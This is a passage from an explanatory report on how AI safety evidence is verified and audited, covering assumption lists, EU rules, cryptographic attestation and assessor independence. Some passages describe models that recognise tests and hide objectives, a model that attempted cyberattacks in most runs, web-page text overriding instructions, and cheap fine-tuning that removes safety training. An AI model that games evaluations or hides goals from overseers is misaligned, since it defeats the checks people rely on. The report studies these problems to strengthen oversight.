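This reply holds for a model that misbehaves fairly often, but it is weaker for one that would wait for a rare opportunity, since no set of scenarios is likely to include that opportunity. The ten tests also aren't independent if the model can recognize them all as tests from the same clue. A similar objection is that aviation manages with tests and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu point out in response that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and that nobody knows comparable limits for advanced AI.

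Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their plan is that it risks replacing one fragile assurance with another. In response, they would require three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and would narrow the claims if they don't. They say they would largely change their minds if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

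Narrowing the claims is good advice whether or not the probes work. A report of how a model behaved in 100 scenarios is useful, and it stays true even if the model recognised every scenario.

### Assumptions of use

Car makers have long had to decide when safety evidence about a part still applies in a new setting. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops before knowing which car will use it. The supplier must record its assumptions about the car. For a brake controller, it might assume that the temperature stays below 125°C and that another component cuts the power within ten milliseconds of a fault signal. The car maker must confirm each assumption. If one is false, the car maker must change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

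The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when nobody does this. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up with four scientific satellites on board. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 4 never produced a value that high, and the programmers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected because they saw a wide safety margin. Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off, but the software still ran it. The rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit had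 failed a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software.

The software's good record on Ariane 4 was accurate, but it depended on Ariane 4's flight path. The engineers had left Ariane 5's path out of the unit's specification, and nobody had tested the unit against that path. The board found that a ground test of this kind could have exposed the fault.

An AI developer could adopt the car makers' rule by listing the assumptions behind each result: no tools, these safeguards, this system prompt, English only, adult patients. A cryptographic fingerprint can tie a report to one model file, but the file doesn't include most of these assumptions. The rule would work less well for AI than for brakes. Engineers know that heat affects a chip, so they record the temperature. But before *Emergent Misalignment*, few developers would have thought to list "no training on insecure code"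 as an assumption behind a result about general conversation. Developers could use a list to catch changes that people already know are dangerous, such as a new tool, but they would have to retest to catch the rest.

### How evidence travels under EU law

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to give documentation to the businesses that build products on them. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

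The documentation must give those businesses a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how it interacts with outside software. Safety test results aren't on the list. Developers of models with systemic risk must record their evaluation results in detail, but that record is for the regulator. A vendor can receive everything on the list and still not know what the developer tested.

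The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, sets out when a developer may rely on evidence about an earlier model. For each systemic risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

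The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known differences in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

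These conditions are sensible, and a system given a browser would often fail them, because a browser opens new ways to cause harm. The conditions seem weaker on behaviour. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although their cyber skills were broadly similar. If they had been released in the reverse order, skill benchmarks would have given little warning of the increase. The Code's last condition covers behaviour, but only differences that the developer knows about.

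Companies that modify somebody else's model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning far below that threshold can undo a model's safety training, as Qi and colleagues did for less than 20 cents.

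### A chat model's report and a browser

Suppose the developer in the hospital example trains its model further and releases version 4.4, which can browse the web. Its sales team offers the hospital a test report on version 4.1, a chat model without tools. The hospital can sort the claims in the old report by what made each one true.

| Claim about version 4.1 | Status for version 4.4 with a browser | Reason |
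|---|---|---|
| The developer has a team that investigates harmful answers | Carries over | It concerns the company, though the hospital should confirm that the team covers the new product |
| With safeguards off, the model can explain how to make a certain poison | Carries over, as a warning | Neither the update nor the browser is likely to have removed the ability |
| Doctors accepted 480 of 500 answers about medicines | Needs retesting | Training may have changed the answers, and the model may now copy doses from web pages |
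| The model refuses to help with poisonings | Needs retesting with the browser on | Models that refuse in chat may comply when they operate a browser |
| Users can't talk the model out of its instructions | Needs retesting, with new tests | Text on a web page can now try to do this too |
| The model can't send patients' details to anyone outside the hospital | Lapses | It was true only because the model had no tools |

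If the old report also claimed that version 4.1 has no hidden objectives, the hospital shouldn't carry that claim over or repeat the original tests to check it, because those tests couldn't have established it.

For the medicine questions, the developer should run version 4.4 twice, first with the browser off and then with it on. If doctors accept 478 answers with it off and 451 with it on, most of the drop comes from the browser, and the developer might fix it by limiting the model to approved medical sites. If the developer had run only the second test, it might have wasted weeks on the training.

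It should also compare the answers one by one. The small fall from 480 to 478 could mean that version 4.4 corrected 18 of the old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If all 20 concern patients with kidney disease, the kidney ward has a serious problem that the total doesn't show.

Doctors would have to grade 1,000 answers for this, which would take a small team a few days. Spotting the lapsed claim takes no testing. If the old report had listed "no tools" next to the claim about patients' details, a purchasing officer could have crossed out that claim without knowing anything about language models.

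## Can cryptography make AI safety evidence trustworthy?

A purchasing officer comparing a report on version 4.1 with the product on offer has to trust the vendor about which version it is selling. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. It can also prove that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model, even when the developer keeps the model secret, but someone still has to judge whether the test was any good.

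### Signed files and component lists

A large model consists of many files, including its weights and settings. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an open project on AI security, recommends that the producer compute a fingerprint of each file and sign a single list of the fingerprints. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. The process takes some computing time, and managing the keys takes effort.

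The recipient must still trust the signer. An insider could also tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points.

Signers can also make claims about a model's behaviour, such as its benchmark score. CoSAI gives these claims the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient can stop trusting A.

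A component list for an AI system would also include the training data and other ingredients. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a compliance manifest modelled on software component lists, a signed, machine-readable record of a model's fingerprint, intended use, data sources, test results and known limitations. One sample manifest, for an invented system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, includes the limitation "not validated for pediatric patients". The hospital could have learned of the dose test's worst finding from a field like that. But the developer fills in the field, so a buyer has to trust the developer to mention the problem.

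Another sample manifest lists a third-party audit report only by its fingerprint. A buyer could use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the report is genuine, but the manifest doesn't show who wrote the report or what they concluded. A purchasing system that counted this entry as a passed audit would repeat the error of the vendor's "letter on file".

### How a signature can expose a false statement

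Wasi and colleagues describe the manifest as "a minimum verifiable baseline rather than a truth oracle". They accept that a signature guarantees that a record has not been altered since it was signed, but not that the record is truthful, which requires that someone actually ran the evaluation on a representative, unmanipulated test set.

They also argue that signatures help with truthfulness indirectly, by making false claims "provable rather than merely disputable". Suppose the developer advertises 96% on the dose test and outside doctors later get 81%. If the 96% figure appeared only in a brochure, the developer can reply that it referred to another version or other questions. A signed record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the questions rules out that reply, because an auditor can rerun the test on files with those fingerprints and the developer can't deny having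 signed the result.

This is a good argument, but it depends on the auditor getting the files. If the developer has deleted the old model or won't release the questions, the auditor can't check the two fingerprints against anything. Small gaps also prove little, since doctors disagree about grades and models' answers vary. And if a developer carefully chooses which true statements to sign, no one can disprove them.

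### An audit inside protected hardware

Developers rarely want to hand over a model's weights, and auditors don't want to hand over their questions, because a developcould train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts both the weights and the questions inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run it.

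1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A cloud computer starts an enclave from publicly known software. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint and the enclave's public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check that the software is what they expected and that the signature leads back to the hardware's maker. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
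4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and computes one overall score.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The enclave publishes the record in a transparency log.
6. When customers use the model later, a new enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model and its score.

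Under this scheme, the vendor in the hospital example could not have run version 4.3 on the strength of version 4.1's audit.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The lack of a GPU had a larger effect than the enclave. Running the model on an ordinary processor with no enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times the GPU cost, and adding the enclave multiplied that by about 2.2.

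If the 500 dose answers came to 200,000 tokens, this audit would cost about $12 instead of 24 cents and take 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. A developer could easily run it once per version, but could hardly serve customers that slowly.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, but could slow systems with standard settings by 30% to 40%. Checking that a processor and GPU are genuine takes about 1.2 seconds in total, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

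Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers of this hardware have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for low overhead. That is worrying if the developer under audit owns the building that houses the computer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the particular hardware design and the checker's list of approved software, which must be up to date.

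Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which maker to trust. However, each additional enclave is another place the weights could leak from.

Doctors graded the answers in the dose test, and they can't work inside an enclave. The auditor could use an automatic grader instead, but the signed score would include its mistakes. Or the doctors could grade the answers outside the enclave and sign their own statement, but buyers would have to trust them in the ordinary way.

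### Records of training data and single answers

Enclaves can produce records of more than test scores. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to back up the descriptions that developers publish with their models. The records cover the make-up of the training data (such as the proportion of women), which data and settings produced a model, how accurate it was on a given test set, and which input led to which output. A buyer can combine them to learn that an answer came from a particular model and how accurate that model was on the test set.

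The buyer has to trust the chip maker and whoever certifies that the datasets are suitable. Duddu and colleagues point out that a record confirms which computation ran, but that the program could still contain a bug.

Making a record added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. For single predictions, it added between 39% and 3,955%, because a hardware signature took about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to make a prediction. The fix is to have the hardware certify a key once, which ordinary software then uses to sign each answer. These figures exclude the time added by running inside an enclave. The largest model also had fewer than 15 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the figures are a poor guide to how much time would be added for a modern chatbot.

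*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a draft format for signed receipts, one for each answer a model gives. A receipt contains fingerprints of the model, the request and the response, the time, and a link to the hardware's own evidence. The customer can send a random number with the request and check that it appears in the receipt, so the provider can't pass off an old receipt as new.

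A receipt proves less than it appears to. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the fingerprints don't show that the model produced the response to that request, or that the response was correct. They also don't show that the named model ran. To establish that, the customer must separately verify the enclave's software and how it loads models. This version covers only the main processor, so a provider must not present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was protected, even though large models run most of their computation there.

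### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test results. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its secret weights and runs the model on a public set of questions. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that weights with that fingerprint give that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

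*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the proofs work. The developer rewrites the model's calculations as equations and fixes all the intermediate values with cryptographic fingerprints, so that it can't change them later. Many of the equations are long sums, which the verifier checks by sending the developer random challenges instead of adding up the terms. Each challenge halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 challenges. A developer with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply to one of them.

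To accept such a proof, the relying party has to trust the mathematics and the software that turned the model into equations, but not a chip maker. Producing the proof takes the developer a lot of computing time. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single step of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, although checking the proof took under three seconds.

Later systems are far faster. Xia and colleagues list one that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one pass for each of the 500 dose questions would take more than four and a half days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a model of the same size and 512 tokens, counting only the operations its proof covers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes only milliseconds,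 but it achieves this speed by giving up the usual cryptographic assumptions.

Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's report of 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model with full zero-knowledge proofs. That speed would cut the dose test to about an hour. But the figure comes from the vendor's blog and is well over a thousand times the speed per parameter of the other provers they list for generated text, so a buyer should probably ask for a demonstration.

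### Records that work only once

All of these records are portable, so a vendor can show a true record to a buyer whose situation it doesn't fit. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes records that are each valid for a single action. For example, before prescribing a controlled drug, an AI agent requests permission from a central service. It receives a random identifier for that prescription and a list of the evidence it needs. It then collects signed statements from three independent sources, which check the patient's record, possible drug interactions and the prescriber's licence.

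Each source signs its finding together with the identifier and an expiry time. The central service accepts a finding only if the signature is valid, the identifier matches and the expiry time hasn't passed. If the agent tries to reuse one patient's interaction check for another patient, the identifier won't match, and the agent can't replace it without invalidating the signature.

An assessor could bind its letter in the same way to one hospital's purchase of version 4.3, with access to patient records, until 30 June. The vendor could not use the letter for version 4.4 or with another hospital.

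The vendor and the hospitals lose portability, which is the whole attraction of such evidence. Each of fifty hospitals would need its own letter and would have to renew it. The assessor would not necessarily have to repeat its $100,000 review for each hospital, since it can confirm that the hospital's product matches the one it tested and sign again. But it has to be available for every purchase and renewal. The burden is greater for an agent's everyday actions. A hospital that issues 2,000 prescriptions a day would need 6,000 fresh statements a day. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the delay and engineering work may be out of proportion for routine tasks.

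Expiry also only limits the damage from changes. A licence can lapse a minute after the source confirms it.

### Three failures that genuine signatures allow

Even if every signature is valid and nobody has tampered with a file, the hospital could still misjudge the model's safety in at least three ways. The auditor's questions might leave out children. The auditor might honestly test version 4.1 while the hospital uses 4.3. Or the developer might run the test ten times and publish only the best result. A model with only a 10% chance of passing any one run has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten.

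| Technique | Questions leave out children | Test of 4.1, product is 4.3 | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Misses it | Catches it if the test report includes the fingerprint and the buyer has the files | Misses it |
| Component list or manifest | Catches it only if the author admits the gap | Catches it if the list includes the right fingerprint | Misses it |
| Protected-hardware audit | Misses it | Catches it automatically if customers' enclaves check the log | Misses it unless every run reaches the log |
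| Hardware-backed property record | Catches it only if a certifier rejects the test set | Catches it if the buyer also gets records for live answers | Misses it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Catches it only if the questions are public and somebody reads them | Catches it if a customer challenges an answer | Misses it |
| Signed receipt | Misses it | Catches it if the customer compares fingerprints and verifies the enclave | Misses it |
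| Action-bound record | Misses it | Catches it if the issuer checks the version before signing | Misses it |

Cryptographic checks are good at detecting when a hospital has a different version of an AI system from the one that was tested, because they are designed to compare fingerprints. But the signed record has to cover the system's tools and instructions as well as its weights. Otherwise, the fingerprints can match even when the product behaves differently.

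Nearly all of these cryptographic methods fail to prevent a developer from running an evaluation ten times and publishing only the best result, because the published run really happened. A log would help if every run had to appear in it. But whoever operates the computer controls the enclave's connection to the outside world, and could block it to keep a run out of the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

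An auditor could close much of this gap by publishing the test plan in a transparency log before the test. The plan would include the number of runs, the grading rule, and fingerprints of the model and the questions. The fingerprints don't reveal the questions. If the plan lists ten runs and the report covers one, any reader can see that nine are missing. A developer might file ten plans and abandon nine, so buyers would also need to count any plan without a result as a failure. The auditor has to keep the questions secret until the run so that the developer can't practise on them in private first.

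A plan or signature won't reveal bad questions. Someone who knows children's medicine has to read them, which is awkward if they are secret. One solution is for the auditor to commit to all 500 questions in advance, using the same kind of tree of fingerprints as a certificate log, and then let an outside doctor pick 50 at random to read. The auditor can prove that those 50 belong to the committed set. If 100 of the 500 questions concern children, as the auditor says, the doctor should find about ten in the sample, compared with about one if only ten of the 500 do. The auditor would have to replace the 50 questions before the next audit because the doctor has seen them.

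### Secret weights, secret questions and borrowed authority

The best argument for these tools is that they allow audits that otherwise wouldn't happen. If the developer won't release its weights and the auditor won't release its questions, one of them normally has to give way, usually the auditor, who then tests on the developer's terms. An enclave keeps both the weights and the questions secret and still gives outsiders a result that neither party could have made up. Schnabl and colleagues add that it prevents innocent mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version. Since developers now release new versions every few months, that benefit alone may justify a slowdown of a few per cent.

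The main objection is that a precise signature can make a weak test seem trustworthy. South and colleagues concede that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will do so inside an enclave too. Valid provenance does not show that software is safe either, since TanStack's malicious packages had it.

The design in *Attestable Audits* could give a weak test authority in this way. Large models may not fit in an enclave, so the design lets a developer compress the model first, and the hardware signs a record that the small model came from the full one. The developer can then deploy the full model and present the small one's audit as what Schnabl and colleagues call "a valid approximation". But the signature proves only that the compression took place. In their experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of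 general knowledge and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although a difference in context size may explain part of the gap. A buyer could verify every signature linking the full model to the score without noticing that nobody had tested the full model.

This is a reason to sign narrower statements rather than go back to unsigned letters, which can hide the same weakness and are easier to forge. For example, a signed record could state that doctors accepted 480 of 500 answers from version 4.1, run without tools, and that 14 of the 20 failures concerned children. That would give a hospital much less false comfort than a badge marked "audited". Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases a single overall score, so the auditor would have to write the test program to report the children's results separately.

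## Who should choose, pay and check the assessor?

An auditor that depends on the developer for its fee has little reason to report the failures on children separately, and may have little reason to report honestly. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)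 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants and randomly assigned each an auditor, whom they paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and college staff visited a sample of these plants near the end of the experiment.

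The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

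Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of dust readings were within the limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Assigned auditors gave false passes about 80% less often, although too many of their readings still fell just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

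Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the worst polluters risked much harsher penalties if their readings were reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

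Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

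An AI developer that hires its own assessor creates the same conflict of interest. In finance, ratings that sellers paid for had similar problems, and FedRAMP assessors reportedly voiced their doubts about a client only in private. Evidence from Gujarat also suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may achieve little if clients still choose and pay their assessors and nobody repeats the work.

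Repeating an assessor's tests is harder for AI systems than for industrial plants. Someone revisiting a Gujarat plant could measure the same pollutant and compare it with a legal limit. Few AI safety claims have an agreed limit, the developer may have changed the model since the first test, and a model that recognises tests might pass both times. Spot checks would work best on tests that another assessor can reproduce, such as the 500 dose questions, and on whether the first assessor ran its tests at all.

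The market for AI audits is also much smaller. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced models. An assessor might need months to learn how one of them works, and assigning a new assessor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work. A developer would also need a reason to act on a bad report. The dirtiest plants had one because the regulator could cut off their power.

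### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

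The companies later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

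Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and the standards will be the company's own. A developer could truthfully tell customers on 1 January that it has an independent safety auditor before that auditor has tested anything. A purchasing officer might easily record this as "independently audited".

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. That is a fair defence of a two-page document, since the companies previously had no common commitment to outside audits of their controls.

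The most specific criticism has come from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one of them might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assurance. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

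Both would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out, as the large rating agencies did when regulators recognised only a few firms. But they describe the accord accurately, and the worry about undercutting is realistic. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit fell well below the cost of doing one.

### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed plan for such rules, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January, before the accord. ("Frontier" systems are no more than a year behind the most advanced.) They propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and examine each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Some of the researchers also have a professional interest in audits because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

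Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

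Auditors would need to interview staff and see material that companies normally keep secret, such as the model's internals, training methods, records of computing use and minutes of safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

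Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. As Duflo and colleagues note, the board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI version would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

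An overseer can give the firms it oversees authority they haven't earned, as the SEC did when insurance regulators treated its registration of rating agencies as a sign of quality. An AI board that read only auditors' files could do the same for auditors. It would do better if its staff repeated some of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. That would be expensive, but there are so few frontier developers that the board would need to repeat only a few tests each year.

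The accounting rules are not permanent either. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a report that the SEC plans to ease some of the rules adopted after Enron, and that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The firms may be right that the rules help investors, but the fees would give them a reason to defend the rules even if they were wrong.

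The proposal leaves open who should pay. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, developers to use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and people who move between auditors and developers to wait before starting their new jobs. They say payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients "should also be urgently explored".

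### Four other ways to arrange it

Several designs would change who chooses the assessor, who pays, or what the assessor loses by being careless.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | What a careless assessor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Its reputation |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | Its licence |
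| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money |
| Public testing | The government | Taxpayers | Public confidence |
| Pooled funding | The body that runs the pool | Developers, through a levy | Future assignments |

In a system of **licensed verifiers**, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that this is attractive because officials understand the technology less well than the companies do, and because fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers can revise their standards quickly. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has already passed a law that sets up a pilot with up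 to five verifiers.

AI Frontiers objects that the developer would normally still choose and pay the verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business. Supporters can reply that the state would revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had that power too, and it did not prevent false reports. The threat of losing a licence is stronger if the state regularly repeats some of a verifier's tests. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) also criticises the FRONTIER Act for lacking truly independent verification and records made at the time of events, without which "oversight begins too late".

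AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer pays claims from its own capital, while an assessor who makes the same mistake might lose only a client. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to inspect carefully and to charge risky developers more.

The main objection is that an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, but an accident could do $50 billion of harm, and an inspection would cut the chance of that accident from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection is worth $250 million to society but only $5 million to the insurer. Insurers also have few past accidents to base prices on, and some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. Insurers pay only when a developer is legally liable, and Duball points out that liability is hard to determine without concrete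 rules.

Supporters can answer that even a $5 million incentive would pay for a thorough inspection. A law could also make all developers share losses above the limit, as American law does for nuclear power stations, which would give developers a reason to watch one another. Insurers would still need to do their own checks, because an insurer that priced its policies from a certificate would be another party relying on it.

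A government body can test models without depending on the developer for its income. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have carried out some of the most revealing tests of advanced models, including the replay of the Mythos 5 attack. Their work is the best counterexample to Trump's claim to reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. However, governments struggle to match the salaries of AI companies.

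For public testers, a lack of skill may therefore be a smaller problem than limited access and political pressure. They often need the developer's permission to look inside a model, unless a law gives them that right. A government that depends on a product, or wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors, may also be slow to publish unfavorable results. Publishing test plans and results on a fixed schedule would make such delays easier to notice.

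**Pooled funding.** Developers pay into a common fund, and the body that runs it assigns and pays the assessors. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but nobody has shown that it works in a market this small. If six companies paid equally into a voluntary pool, any of them could remove a sixth of the assessors' income by leaving. The developers might also try to control the body that runs the fund, or complain that it sends them assessors who don't understand their systems.

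A compulsory levy would solve the first problem, and American listed companies already fund their accounting board this way. Assigning assessors for several years would give them time to learn. Getting such a system adopted may be politically harder than designing it. In 2010 Congress considered a similar system for assigning rating agencies to structured securities but settled for a study, and the SEC never adopted it.

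### What an assessor owes its readers

An assessor has a contract with whoever hired it, usually the developer. A hospital that relies on the report normally has no such contract, so it would have to argue that the assessor owed it a duty of care.

In the leading American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had approved the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that was insolvent. Ultramares relied on those accounts, lent money to Stern and lost it. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to Ultramares for ordinary carelessness, because otherwise one mistake could expose them to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But accountants who certified something without honestly believing it could be liable for fraud, even to people who weren't their clients.

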